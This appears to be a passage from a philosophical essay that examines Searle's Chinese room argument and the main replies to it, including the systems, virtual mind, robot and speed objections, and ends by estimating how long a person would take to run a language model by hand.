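The example refutes the general principle, but a narrower one might still be true, that no part of a person understands something the person doesn't. Searle could say that neither the area of cortex that proves theorems nor the operator who answers questions understands anything. Copeland finds this reply unpromising, partly because Searle is happy to say that his brain understands English, which allows that a part of a person can understand something. This doesn't refute the narrower principle, because Searle understands English too. A counterexample would need a part that understands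 something the person doesn't, and the two sides disagree about whether there could be such a part, so Copeland can't produce an undisputed one. But Searle offers no argument for the narrower principle, and a believer in strong AI has no reason to grant it, so Searle would beg the question if he used it as a premise.

### Is the man the computer?

Restrepo thinks the critics have avoided the difficulty too easily, because the man in the story is the computer. He imagines a lawyer whose client has shot a boy. The lawyer argues that the man and the gun together committed the murder, so his client, who sits in court without the gun, may be innocent. No jury would accept this. Restrepo argues that a man who computes with paper and pencils is a computer, just as a man who kills with a gun is a murderer.

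Restrepo also points out that "computer" was once a job title. Businesses and governments employed thousands of people to calculate by fixed methods, and Turing modelled his machines on them. If the systems reply were correct, Restrepo says, a manager could have refused to pay these people on the grounds that the whole office, including the pencils and erasers, did the calculating.

If strong AI implies that anything that computes in this sense understands, Restrepo is right that the operator's ignorance counts against it, and the narrow argument is valid and doesn't equivocate. But the comparison with the gun is weaker than it looks, because a murderer supplies the intention to kill and the gun only carries it out. Everything to do with Chinese comes from the rules and the stored characters, not from the operator. A believer in strong AI could also give up the claim that whoever runs the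 program understands, and claim only that running it produces understanding.

Restrepo argues that the man who runs the program does understand Chinese, so he does not conclude that Searle has refuted strong AI. His defence of the inference therefore depends on disputing a point that most of Searle's critics had conceded, that the man does not understand Chinese.

### The virtual mind reply

The AI researcher Marvin Minsky and, separately, Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher had already made the weaker claim in their 1980 comments on Searle's article. According to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the virtual mind reply, running the program may create a new mind that is neither the operator nor the whole system. The usual comparison is with characters in a video game. A character may be clever or stupid, or speak only Chinese, even if the console running the game isn't and doesn't.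 On this view, we should ask whether running the program creates any understanding of Chinese, not whether the operator or the room understands it.

The philosopher David Cole developed this reply by asking what the conversation would be like. Schank's programs could answer only a few questions about what had happened to someone in a restaurant, but Searle meant his argument to apply to a program that could handle any conversation. People would ask such a program how tall it was, what it had eaten for breakfast and what it thought of Mao. The answers would not describe Searle's height or breakfast, and his beliefs and memories would play no part in producing them. Cole concluded that if anyone in the room understands Chinese, it is someone other than Searle.

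He then imagined a single program that answers questions in both Chinese and Korean. The Chinese and Korean answers seem to come from two people with different memories and beliefs, each of whom says he doesn't know the other's language. If there are minds behind these answers, there must be two, because one mind can't both know Korean and not know it. Two minds can't both be identical with the one operator, or with the one system that contains him. Cole's example therefore also counts against the simplest form of the systems reply, in which the understanding belongs to the system.

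Cole's argument doesn't prove that there are any minds behind the answers. A novelist can write letters from two characters with different memories, and we don't conclude that the characters have minds. The comparison isn't perfect, because the novelist understands both letters, while the operator understands neither language. Still, fluent answers in two voices are evidence of two minds only if fluent answers are evidence of a mind at all, which Searle denies. Cole concludes only that if running the program creates understanding, the operator is not the one who understands.

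That is enough to weaken Searle's argument. The operator would say that he saw only meaningless shapes whether or not there were a second mind, so we can't use his report to determine whether there is one.

Memorising the program doesn't help Searle here. Cole and Block both said the result would resemble multiple personality, with two people in one head. Damper quotes a similar suggestion by Dennett, that the English speaker may have been "engulfed within another person" who understands Chinese.

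### Harnad's and Penrose's objections

Many people would rather give up strong AI than accept a second mind in the operator's head. One of them is the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who thinks the memorised version defeats the systems reply. Damper reports that Harnad accuses Searle's critics of "heroics" when they say that some different configuration of Searle's parts understands Chinese. Harnad calls this hypothesis ad hoc, meaning that people adopt it only to rescue their theory and have no other evidence for it.

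Harnad is right that there is no independent evidence for the second mind, but Searle's critics did not invent it just to escape his argument. Functionalists already believed that organisation is what matters for having a mind. If so, a man who carried out the right organisation in his head would give rise to a mind there. This consequence of strong AI is strange, but strangeness alone doesn't refute a theory. Harnad himself wrote that such speculations show "only that the CRA [Chinese room argument] is not a proof", and Damper remarks that Searle's critics would happily agree. Harnad's concession is a large one, because Searle presented the argument as a refutation.

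The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose also rejects the virtual mind reply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he imagines a room as large as India, with the country's inhabitants doing the processing. He finds it very implausible that a "disembodied 'understanding'" could accompany a person's work on the program without affecting that person's own consciousness. But if the inhabitants are acting as a processor, we shouldn't expect any of them to notice what the whole process achieves. Each sees even less of it than Searle's operator does. Penrose has other reasons, drawn from Gödel's incompleteness proof, for thinking that computation can't account for consciousness. Without them, he is relying on a judgement his opponents don't share, that a strange system has no mind.

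### The argument in modal logic

Several philosophers have tried to find the fault by restating the argument in modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity. In 2006 Damper used a scheme that the philosopher Roy Sorensen had devised for thought experiments that aim to refute a theory. As Mulder and Muller (2023), in *Modal-Logical Reconstructions of Thought Experiments*, present it, the scheme has five premises that are meant to be inconsistent. Applied to the Chinese room, they are roughly these:

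1. Strong AI is true.
2. If strong AI is true, a certain principle about running the Chinese program holds necessarily.
3. If this principle held and Searle ran the program by hand, answering as a native speaker would, he would understand Chinese.
4. It is impossible for Searle to understand Chinese.
5. It is possible for Searle to run the program by hand and answer in this way.

Searle keeps the last four and gives up strong AI. The fourth is too strong as it stands, because Searle could take Chinese lessons. It has to mean that he couldn't understand Chinese just by running the program. The list is useful because each critic has to choose a premise to reject. Someone who gives the systems reply can reject the third, because on that view the principle implies that the system would understand Chinese, not that Searle would.

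Mulder and Muller found that the five premises are in fact consistent. The third is a statement about what would happen if something else were the case. In the standard logic, such a statement can be true merely because the imagined situation is too remote from the actual world to count, so the five premises could all be true together. To prevent this, Mulder and Muller add the premise that if a situation is possible, anything that would be true if it came about is possible too. This repairs the logic, but it gives Searle's critics another premise to question. It also doesn't show that Searle, rather than the system, would be the one who understood.

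Shaffer (2009), in *A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room*, locates the problem in a similar place. His version begins with six statements that describe the room, including that the occupant knows no Chinese and that his answers match a fluent speaker's. Its crucial premise is that if these six statements can all be true together, syntax is not sufficient for mental content (what a thought or other mental state is about). Shaffer divides this premise in two:

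- If the six statements can be true together, the occupant lacks the mental states that a native speaker has.
- If the occupant lacks those states, syntax is not sufficient for mental content.

Shaffer doesn't dispute the first. The second is the step Copeland had objected to, from the operator to everything else. Shaffer says Searle can't defend this step by declaring it a logical truth that syntax is not sufficient for meaning, because that is Searle's conclusion. But Shaffer thinks Searle's opponents also beg the question when they assert that the occupant, or the room, understands Chinese.

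Shaffer proposes a weaker reply. He describes a possible world in which meaning emerges from any sufficiently rich system of syntax. That world may be ours, and if it isn't, it differs from ours only in this respect. He sees no contradiction in such a world, and compares the way meaning emerges there to the way liquidity emerges in ours. He concludes that defenders of strong AI need only say that syntax *could* be sufficient for meaning.

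Nute (2011), in *A Logical Hole the Chinese Room Avoids*, replied that Shaffer had misread the crucial premise. Shaffer took Searle to be saying that meaning never arises from syntax in any possible world, whereas Searle needs only to say that it doesn't always do so. If one student studies hard and fails the exam, studying hard is not sufficient for passing, even if another student studied hard and passed. Similarly, Searle needs only one possible world with the syntax and no meaning, even if the syntax does produce meaning in Shaffer's world.

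Shuyi Feng, a philosopher at Wuhan University, later argued that neither of them had settled the matter. 冯 (2020), in *模态版中文屋论证研究*, agrees with Nute about what the premise means but points out that Nute never shows it to be true. Shaffer's position is no better. To say that syntax is sufficient for meaning is to say that, necessarily, where there is the right syntax there is meaning. In S5, a standard system of modal logic, whatever is possibly necessary is necessary:

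◇□p → □p

Here ◇ means "possibly", □ means "necessarily" and p is any statement. So if syntax is even possibly sufficient in this sense, it *is* sufficient, and Searle is wrong. Shaffer's claim is therefore as strong as the one he wanted to avoid.

Shaffer's failure to find a contradiction in his imagined world doesn't justify such a strong claim. 冯 compares it with Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. We can suppose that the conjecture is true or that it is false without noticing a contradiction, yet one of the two is impossible. To justify saying that the conjecture is possibly true in this sense, we would need evidence that it is true.

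Shaffer could answer that in his world meaning arises from syntax by a law of nature, and that laws of nature might have been different. Such a world is much easier to accept. But then syntax is sufficient for meaning only given that law, and Searle can point to another world where the law doesn't hold, so Nute's objection would apply again.

### What each side has to show

"The system might understand Chinese" can mean two things. It can mean that in some possible world the program is enough to make the system understand, which, as 冯 showed, can be as hard to establish as strong AI itself. Or it can mean only that nothing Searle has said rules this out. People use "might" in this second sense when they say that Goldbach's conjecture might be true or might be false. They aren't claiming that both are possible in the way that Shaffer's argument requires.

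A defender of strong AI needs only the second meaning to block Searle's refutation. Searle set out to prove that the program doesn't produce understanding, and his proof fails if its premises leave open that the system, or a virtual mind, understands. The defender doesn't have to find that mind or explain how it arises. Damper notes that if the systems reply is only that the understanding *could* be in the system as a whole, it differs little from Copeland's logical reply. On that reading, Searle's charge that the systems reply begs the question doesn't apply.

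This defence is easy to make, but it gains the defender little. Someone could say that a doll feels no pain but that the doll and its shelf together might, and we would not take the suggestion seriously just because nobody had disproved it. Believers in strong AI have a better case for the room, since they have a theory about why its organisation matters. But to establish the theory, they must show that there is understanding in the room, that the program produces it, and that the same program would produce it in anything else that ran it. They can't do this by pointing to the excellent Chinese answers, because Searle disputes that such answers are evidence of understanding.

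## Can the argument do without the thought experiment?

Searle's critics found their gap in the step from the operator to the rest of the room. In 1984 he published an argument with no operator in it. It appears in *Can Computers Think?*, a chapter of his book *Minds, Brains and Science*, and its premises are general statements about programs, minds and symbols. In the slightly fuller wording he used later, it goes roughly like this:

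1. Computer programs are purely formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself is neither constitutive of semantics nor sufficient for it.
4. Therefore, programs by themselves are neither constitutive of minds nor sufficient for them.

If syntax were "constitutive" of semantics, meaning would consist in it.

A program's rules, like those in the room, mention only the shapes of symbols. Under a typical rule, when a machine in a certain state reads a certain symbol on its tape, it erases the symbol or prints another, then goes into a new state. Searle says the zeros and ones on the tape don't even stand for numbers. Minds are different because thoughts are about things. Someone who wishes for a cold beer is in a state that is about beer, whatever words go through her head.

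The argument is valid, and few people dispute that programs are formal or that thoughts have contents. Searle thought nearly everyone in the debate already accepted his premises. He also thought no new technology could affect the conclusion, because a faster computer, or one inside a robot, would still only be running a program.

This reduced the Chinese room to an illustration, which Searle used only to "remind us of a fact that we knew all along". When the philosopher Dale Jacquette attacked the thought experiment in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* in 1989, Searle replied in the same journal by restating the argument from general premises. He called this a "derivation from axioms", as quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In his 1990 *Scientific American* article, *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, he told his critics that his argument had nothing to do with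 common sense. He had already denied relying on intuition in 1980, but now he had premises that don't mention an imagined case. If we can know they are true without consulting the story, then critics who argue about intuitions are not addressing his argument.

### What supports the third premise?

Searle gave several answers. In the abstract of his 1980 article, he proposed to establish his main claim by showing that a person could run the program and still lack the relevant intentionality (the property of being about something). In 1984 he called the third premise a "conceptual truth". In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, his 1990 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, he called it a "simple logical truth". In *Scientific American* he first said the Chinese room had demonstrated it, then added that at one level it was "true by definition".

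The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the thought experiment as the support for the third premise of Searle's new argument. If so, the new argument has the same gap as the old one, because the story still concerns only the operator. Searle answered in 1984 that the operator can't figure out what the symbols mean, "but then neither does the whole system", which is the step from part to whole that Copeland calls invalid.

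If the premise that syntax does not guarantee semantics is true by definition, it needs no thought experiment to support it. But the definitions establish only that syntax and semantics are different notions, and one thing can guarantee a different thing. For example, the lengths of a triangle's sides are different from the sizes of its angles, but if the three sides are equal, the three angles must be equal too. We learn this from a proof, and we would need something similar to learn that syntax does not guarantee semantics.

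Searle offered a short proof of the premise, arguing that anyone who tries to imagine it being false runs into inconsistencies. He supposed that some undetectable Chinese thinking is going on in the room, and asked what makes the symbol manipulation into thinking with Chinese contents. One answer is that the programmers were Chinese speakers who meant the symbols that way. But the operator might get bored and decide to treat the symbols as moves in a chess game, and a woman looking in through the window might read them as stock-market predictions. Searle asked which semantics the system would then be "giving off", and concluded that the symbols have none of their own.

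This argument doesn't depend on whether the operator understands Chinese. It uses a distinction Searle drew in 1980, when some critics pointed out that the symbols in the room do have meaning, since they are Chinese writing. He replied that writing has only the meaning readers give it, whereas a thought has its meaning intrinsically, without anyone interpreting it. The third premise is about this intrinsic meaning.

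However, the fact that onlookers can interpret something in many ways doesn't show that it has no intrinsic meaning. A clever enough onlooker could interpret the nerve-cell firings in a Chinese speaker's brain as a game of chess while she thought about breakfast, and her thoughts would still be about breakfast. Something other than the onlooker's choice gives them that meaning, and Searle thinks it is the brain's biology. He can fairly ask what could do this in a computer, but there might be an answer.

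### The luminous room

Searle's article appeared beside one by the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland (1990), *Could a Machine Think?* They agreed with him that the room doesn't understand Chinese. They also thought that traditional AI would probably not produce a thinking machine, because it performed poorly at tasks that brains do quickly and well. But they objected to Searle's argument that it couldn't. His third premise might be true, they said, but he was in no position to say that it was. Traditional AI research rested on the hypothesis that the right manipulation of symbols, properly connected to inputs and outputs, could produce a mind. Searle's third premise assumed that this hypothesis was false, and by their estimate it already carried "90 percent of the weight" of his conclusion.

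To show what was wrong, they invented an argument of the same form about light:

1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
2. The essential property of light is luminance, or brightness.
3. Forces by themselves are neither constitutive of luminance nor sufficient for it.
4. Therefore, electricity and magnetism are neither constitutive of light nor sufficient for it.

They imagined someone making this argument soon after 1864, when the physicist James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. To support the third premise, Maxwell's opponent describes a man in a dark room who moves a bar magnet up and down. According to Maxwell, this sends out electromagnetic waves, so the room should light up. But anyone who has played with magnets knows that it stays pitch dark. The opponent finds it inconceivable that one could make light just by moving forces around.

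The conclusion is false, because light *is* electromagnetic waves. The argument is valid, so one of its premises must be false, and it is the third. The man's magnet produces waves of the same kind as light, but he moves it about 10¹⁵ times too slowly, and the waves are too long and too weak for human eyes. The Churchlands' point was that the dark room is no evidence about the nature of light. If Maxwell had said in 1864 that the room was full of very feeble light, people would have laughed at him. He needed more research into whether electromagnetic waves behave exactly as light does. Some later critics drew a different conclusion from the example, that Searle's room is likewise just too slow.

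Even if we don't call the man's slow waves light, the third premise is false, because it rules out all forces, and waves of the right frequency are light. Similarly, nobody thinks that all symbol manipulation produces meaning. A defender of strong AI thinks that some very complicated program would, so Searle needs to show that no program could.

People have made this mistake before. The Churchlands mention that the philosopher George Berkeley found it unintelligible that sound could consist of compression waves in air, and that Goethe couldn't conceive of light as small particles. As late as the twentieth century, some people couldn't imagine that inanimate matter, however organised, might be enough for life. These examples show that a premise of this kind can seem obvious and be false, particularly when we understand little about one of the things it concerns. The Churchlands thought that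 nobody in 1990 understood meaning well enough to say what could or couldn't produce it. The examples don't show that Searle is wrong, since people have also been right to find things inconceivable.

### Symbols and causes

Searle answered that the two cases differ because light is a physical phenomenon and its explanation as electromagnetic radiation is causal throughout, while formal symbols have no physical causal powers. Further research might show that electromagnetic waves have surprising effects, but zeros and ones have only abstract properties, all of which we already know.

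Searle presented the Churchlands with a dilemma: they could mean either syntax in the abstract or the physics of the machine running the program. Abstract syntax, unlike electromagnetism, causes nothing. The machine does have physical effects, such as the heat and hum of Searle's own computer. He granted that it was logically possible for a computer to give off consciousness too, although he thought the idea scientifically out of the question. But a believer in strong AI can't rely on this possibility, because according to strong AI the hardware is irrelevant.

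In this answer, Searle granted that symbols do have one effect, since in a running machine they bring about whatever the program does next. His opponents needed no more than that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Chalmers later parodied the argument. In the parody, recipes are syntactic, syntax can't make anything crumbly, and cakes are crumbly, so nobody can make a cake by following a recipe.

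The parody confuses a recipe with the act of baking. A recipe on a page can't make anything crumbly, but a cook who follows it sets off a physical process that can. Similarly, Daniel Dennett pointed out that a program lying on a shelf can't even add. When a machine runs the program, its parts cause one another to change state in a pattern that the program determines. By Chalmers's (1994) definition, a physical system runs a computation when its states cause one another in the pattern that the formal steps prescribe.

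This gives the Churchlands a way out of Searle's dilemma. The mind might depend on the causal pattern that anything must have to run the program, rather than on abstract symbols or the properties of silicon. Silicon chips, water pipes and a man with a rule book could all have this pattern. Under strong AI, the hardware only has to maintain it.

The recipe also helps Searle, though. It lists ingredients as well as steps, which a program doesn't, and a cook who followed every step with sand instead of flour wouldn't get a cake. Searle thinks that understanding depends on what brains are made of, or on something with equivalent powers, and copying a pattern often isn't enough. A computer simulation of digestion can't digest a pizza, and a simulated rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet. But some things, such as addition, do depend only on the pattern. An abacus and an electronic calculator can both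 be used to get the right sum, although they're made of different materials. The dispute is over whether understanding is more like digestion or more like addition, and the parody doesn't settle it.

The parody does show that "program" has two meanings in Searle's argument. If a program is an abstract set of instructions, all three premises may well be true, and the conclusion with them. But that conclusion is compatible with strong AI, whose supporters never claimed that instructions have a mind when nothing is running them. If a program is a running process, the third premise has to mean that no process has mental contents just because of its causal pattern. That contradicts strong AI, but it is neither a definition nor an obvious truth of logic.

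In his presidential address, Searle tried to rule this out. He argued that syntax isn't a physical property like mass. Something counts as a zero or a one only because somebody treats it that way, and if we are free enough in choosing what to count, we can find any program in any large object. His example was the wall behind him, which he said was running the word processor WordStar because some pattern in its molecules' movements matched the program's structure. If he is right, running a program is not a fact about the machine itself, so it can't be what gives the machine a mind.

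Chalmers answered that his definition excludes such cases. The molecules of a wall may happen to match one run of WordStar, but a computer running WordStar would also have responded appropriately if the user had pressed a different key. Searle allowed that a stricter definition could probably exclude the wall, but he still thought that a physical state counts as a computational one only relative to somebody's interpretation. He said himself that this argument is separate from the Chinese room. Even if it were sound, it wouldn't support the premise that syntax isn't sufficient for semantics, because it concerns whether the machine has any syntax at all.

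### Meaning from relations among symbols

The third premise owes some of its appeal to the way logicians work. They choose a set of symbols and lay down rules for manipulating them, and only afterwards say what the symbols stand for. But they design the rules to fit those meanings, even though the rules refer only to the symbols themselves. For example, one rule allows us to write down "Q" whenever we have "P" and "if P then Q". A machine can follow it by matching shapes, and it will never lead from true sentences to a false one. Searle described the hope that this inspired in people who think the brain is a computer: "If we get the proof theory right the semantics will take care of itself".

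A rule like this keeps track of meanings that the logician has already assigned. Some philosophers go further and hold that a symbol gets its meaning from its role among other symbols. If a system uses a squiggle exactly as we use "and", the squiggle means "and" without anyone having to assign it that meaning. On this view, the symbol for "hamburger" could get its meaning from its connections with the symbols for beef, buns, restaurants and eating. SAM had only a few such connections, but a program that could talk about anything in Chinese would have an enormous number.

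Rapaport (2017) defends a view of this sort in *Semantics as Syntax*. Semantics is usually a relation between symbols and the things they mean. But if a system contains both the symbols and representations of those things, the relation between the symbols and the representations is internal to the system. That makes it syntactic, and the system can work with it by formal rules. If understanding a language requires nothing more, Searle's third premise is false.

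But such relations may never lead to anything outside the system. Someone who tried to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese would find out which characters go with which, but might never discover that any of them had to do with food. Searle's example of the chess players and stockbrokers also applies here, because any subject with the same structure would fit the symbols equally well. A rich enough structure may rule out most of these subjects. A secret message of three letters can be decoded in many ways, but usually only one decoding of a whole book makes sense. However, a codebreaker already knows a language and knows what would make sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jerome Wakefield, who rejects Searle's appeal to ordinary intuitions about meaning, also thinks that computational theories of meaning leave too much undetermined.

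### Meaning from links to the world

Symbols can also get their meaning from causal links to the things they are about. By the time Searle was writing, many philosophers had come to think that words get their meaning this way. In 1981 Hilary Putnam imagined a brain kept alive in a vat and wired to a computer that feeds it an illusory world. The brain may produce something that sounds like English, but Putnam argued that its word "vat" doesn't refer to vats, because no vat has ever had the right kind of influence on how the brain uses the word.

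The robot reply applies this idea to the Chinese room. Most of us know what hamburgers are because we have seen and eaten them. A computer that only exchanges written messages has done neither. So its defenders grant that Schank's computer understands nothing, and propose putting a computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs. It could then learn about hamburgers much as a child does.

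Searle answered by putting himself and the room inside the robot's head. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the robot's camera, and some of those he hands out move its limbs, but he doesn't know this. When the robot picks up a hamburger, a symbol arrives in the room, and he can't tell what it means because he doesn't know what caused it. The camera only gives him more symbols to process. Searle thinks the robot's dealings with the world are irrelevant unless some mind represents them.

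Searle also pointed out that if the computer needs causal links to the world to understand, the robot reply has conceded that running the program isn't enough. This is correct about strong AI in its strictest form, which holds that the program alone is enough. But in 1984 he described his target as the view that the right program "with the right inputs and outputs" is sufficient for a mind. If the right inputs are ones that hamburgers and other things cause in the right way, then the robot reply defends something close to the view he was attacking.

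Searle's other answer also depends on the operator's ignorance. According to a causal theory, a symbol can be about hamburgers without anyone in the system knowing what caused it. Similarly, no part of a person's brain checks that the signals from the eye really came from a hamburger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests asking the robot and the operator what they see. The robot might answer in Chinese that it sees an old friend, while the operator might complain in English that he sees the same four walls. So the operator's ignorance of the hamburger doesn't show that the robot's symbol isn't about it. To show that, Searle would need to argue that causal theories of meaning are false.

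Jerry Fodor made an objection of this kind in 1980. He agreed with Searle that running the same program as a brain isn't enough to give something the brain's beliefs, but he argued that a computer might have beliefs about the world if it had the right causal connections to the world. Nobody knew exactly what those connections were, and Fodor spent much of the following two decades trying to work that out. He thought that connections running through a man in the robot's head were probably not the right kind. But Searle had considered only connections of that kind, so it doesn't follow that no others would work.

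By 1991 Fodor had changed his reply. He now said that a system runs a program only if each symbol directly causes the next effect, with nobody in between to read a rule and decide to obey it. The man in the room would then not be running the program, so his failure to understand Chinese would be irrelevant. Searle called this "perhaps the most desperate" of all the criticisms, since Fodor was saying that a man who deliberately carries out the steps of a program is not carrying them out. Searle has the stronger argument here. People once employed as computers followed their rules on purpose, and Fodor, according to Searle, gave no argument for his restriction. But Fodor's 1980 objection doesn't need the restriction, only the claim that a man who passes symbols along without knowing their source may be a poor substitute for whatever links a person's thoughts to the world.

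### Which contents does Searle mean?

Chalmers (1992), in *Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room*, explains why causal links didn't impress Searle by separating two notions of mental content. Externalist content depends on the things outside us that our thoughts refer to, whereas internalist content depends only on what is inside us. Searle means internalist content. He wrote in 1980 that if he were a brain in a vat, he could have exactly the same mental states he has now, though most of his beliefs would be false. Putnam considered much the same case and concluded that the brain couldn't think about vats.

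As Chalmers points out, the robot reply works only for externalist content. If a computer has no internalist content, connecting it to a camera won't supply any. So the robot reply and Searle's answer to it are partly about different things.

Whether the third premise is true therefore depends on which theory of meaning is right. Suppose that nothing has content without causal links to the world. Then syntax by itself isn't sufficient for semantics, and we can know this without imagining a room. The strict form of strong AI would then be false, because a program could run in a sealed computer where its symbols were about nothing. Tim Crane's position is close to this. He thinks the symbols might come to have meaning if the outside world could affect the room, but that anyone who says so has conceded that thinking isn't just symbol manipulation. Searle wanted a stronger conclusion, that the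 robot wouldn't understand either, and a causal theory gives him no reason to say so.

If symbols get their content from their relations to one another, as Rapaport thinks, the third premise is false, because every system that runs the program has those relations.

To rule out the robot as well as the sealed computer, Searle needs his own theory, on which only states that are conscious, or could become conscious, really have content. The third premise then means that neither a program nor its links to the world are enough for conscious understanding. This may be true, but it doesn't follow from the definitions of "syntax" and "semantics", and a believer in strong AI will want a reason to accept it. Searle's reason is that he could follow all the rules, even inside the robot's head, without consciously understanding the Chinese symbols.

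## Does the verdict change when the story is told differently?

Searle's general premises lead back to the man in the room, so his argument depends a good deal on whether we can trust our reaction to that story. We can test the reaction by telling the story differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* distinguishes the scenario in a thought experiment from the narrative that conveys it. In Searle's scenario, someone carries out by hand a program that can pass for a Chinese speaker, and his narrative adds a locked room and batches of paper. We may be reacting to the paper, or to how small and slow everything seems, rather than to the fact that the man is running a program.

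### Intuition pumps

Daniel Dennett had this suspicion from the start. He coined the term "intuition pump" while discussing the Chinese room with the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, and used it in *The milk of human intentionality* (Dennett, 1980), his commentary on Searle's article. An intuition pump, he explained, draws a set of related intuitions out of people by taking them through variations on one story. Searle does this when he starts with the man in the room, then has him memorise the rules, puts him inside a robot and has him operate water pipes, expecting us to reach the same verdict each time.

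In Edge's *Intuition Pumps*, Dennett recalls that he first meant the term as a criticism, calling the Chinese room "not a proper argument but just an intuition pump". But he doesn't think all intuition pumps are bad. He enjoys making them and considers them the real legacy of the history of philosophy, because they give people a way to think about a problem. Williams and Barwich (2025) note in *Science as Intuition Pump* that critics sometimes wrongly take him to dismiss first-person intuition altogether.

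Intuition pumps are meant to leave out distracting details so that we can see what matters, but they mislead us if they leave out something relevant or get their effect from something irrelevant. To check for this, Dennett recommends treating the story as a tool with many settings and trying to "turn all the knobs" (quoted in *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping*). If changing a detail that looks irrelevant changes the verdict, we should trust the verdict less.

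The verdict on Turing's paper machine holds up well when the details change. We would say that the person following the instructions need not know what he is playing, whether the game is chess or draughts, and whether he writes on paper or moves pebbles about. But the Chinese room is Dennett's favourite example of a story whose verdict depends too much on its details.

The test is limited because some changes should alter the verdict. If we replace the operator with a native speaker of Chinese, someone in the room understands the questions, but this doesn't show that our first verdict was unreliable. So we need some idea of which details are relevant before we can learn anything from changing them, and people who disagree about strong AI may also disagree about that.

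### A slow room

A man with a rule book is much slower than a brain or a computer. In *Mind and Baud Rate*, the philosopher Peter Suber (1989) thought this slowness alone made Searle's conclusion much more appealing. The room is about as slow as a post office, and it is hard to see how a post office could be intelligent. If speed makes no difference to whether something has a mind, Searle has changed an irrelevant detail and benefited from our reaction to it.

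The psychologist Steven Pinker made a similar complaint in 1997, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He borrowed the Churchlands' example of the man with the magnet, whose waves are too slow for anyone to see. Pinker said that Searle had slowed the computation down until we no longer think of it as understanding. This could mean that the slow room does understand and we fail to recognise it, or that slow computation really isn't understanding, just as slow waves aren't visible light. On the second reading, we are right about the room but can't conclude anything from it about a fast computer.

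Dennett preferred something like the second reading. In *Fast Thinking*, Dennett (1987) argued that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence, because a creature that can't work out what is happening in time to look after itself isn't intelligent in practice, however complex it is. He imagined two machines running the same program, one of them about a million times slower than the other and made of beer cans tied together with string. Only the fast one could guide a body through the world, so Dennett thought we could say that it literally had a mind and refuse to say so of the slow one. He thought speed mattered relative to the surroundings, not because some mysterious effect appears above a certain speed. If events happened a hundred times more slowly, a mind could slow down by the same factor and lose nothing.

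He even thought that only an organic brain might be able to run the right program fast enough. This would be true if, for example, the molecules inside each nerve cell did a lot of the computing. He thought this was compatible with strong AI, because the brain's chemistry would matter only for speed.

If Dennett is right, the operator is no counterexample, because he runs the program too slowly to produce a mind. But this defence changes the claim Searle attacked, which was that running the right program is enough, whatever runs it. Now the program must also run fast enough for its surroundings. This speed requirement also fits intelligence better than understanding. Searle asked whether the operator understands a story about a hamburger, and a person who took a year to read the story might still understand it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if we met aliens who thought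 a thousand times faster than we do, we wouldn't conclude that we had never understood our own languages.

In *Computation and Consciousness*, Tim Maudlin (1989) imagined a computer that carries out one step every thousand years and spends the other 999 years in pieces, with its parts scattered. It would still be running its program. So anyone who thinks that running a certain program is enough to produce a toothache has to accept that this machine, running that program, would have one, spread over billions of years. Maudlin found this "exceedingly odd" but saw no way to turn the oddness into a rational objection.

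Maudlin rejected the view that consciousness comes from running a program, but his argument didn't depend on anyone's sense of the absurd. He described a machine made of water troughs in which only one arm moves, while a huge mechanism stands idle beside it, ready to take over if the data had been different. Whether the machine counts as running the program depends on the idle part. Maudlin thought that whether it is conscious can't depend on parts that do nothing at the time, so he concluded that consciousness can't consist in running the program. A computationalist can dispute that principle, but it is a stated premise that people can argue about without relying on their intuitions about the machine.

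Speed isn't obviously irrelevant either. Suber points out that a slow processor does the same work as a fast one if it runs the same software, but a balloon shrinks if we cool it and so slow down the air molecules inside. Nobody has shown whether understanding is more like the processor's work or the balloon's size. The objection from speed takes away one reason for feeling sure that the room doesn't understand Chinese, though it gives us no reason to think that it does.

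### One word-piece by hand

Searle didn't say how slow the operator would be, but we can now work it out for a real type of program. A language model produces text one word-piece (a short word or part of a longer one) at a time, by doing arithmetic with a large stock of stored numbers called parameters. Suppose that the operator has to run one with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. For each word-piece, he has to use each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition:

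2 × 7 billion = 14 billion steps

If each step takes him ten seconds, which is fast for long decimals, a single word-piece takes him 140 billion seconds, or about 4,400 years without a break. A reply of a hundred word-pieces would take him about 440,000 years, which is longer than our species has existed. He would also have to do similar work on every word-piece of the question before he could start replying.

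If he worked eight hours a day for forty years, he would complete about 42 million steps, or 0.3 per cent of those needed to produce the first word-piece. The parameters alone, printed at 500 to a page, would fill 28,000 volumes of 500 pages each.

Searle and Dennett were already arguing about the size of the rule book in 1982. In an essay on Searle's article, Hofstadter and Dennett had misquoted him as writing "a few slips of paper" where he had written "bits of paper". Searle accused them of fabricating a quotation that meant the opposite of what he had said. Dennett admitted the mistake in The New York Review of Books but denied that it was deliberate. The misquotation mattered because "a few slips" makes the systems reply sound silly, although "bits of paper" doesn't suggest 28,000 volumes either.

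These figures fill in details that Searle's narrative left out. They don't change his scenario, since he allowed for any program, including one this large. They make it even clearer that the operator wouldn't understand the conversation. He would spend his life multiplying decimals and die long before the first word appeared. But they also make his ignorance less informative, because he sees so little of the process that we would expect him to notice nothing whether or not it produced understanding.

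The figures also make it harder to trust anyone's impression of the whole. Searle asks us to imagine a man giving fluent answers, and we picture someone flicking through a book. Nobody can picture 14 billion steps, so we can't use a mental picture to judge what they would add up to.

### The book of all answers

Searle also leaves readers to imagine the rules. When he says that the Chinese subsystem knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle", the rule book sounds like a list of questions with the answers printed next to them.

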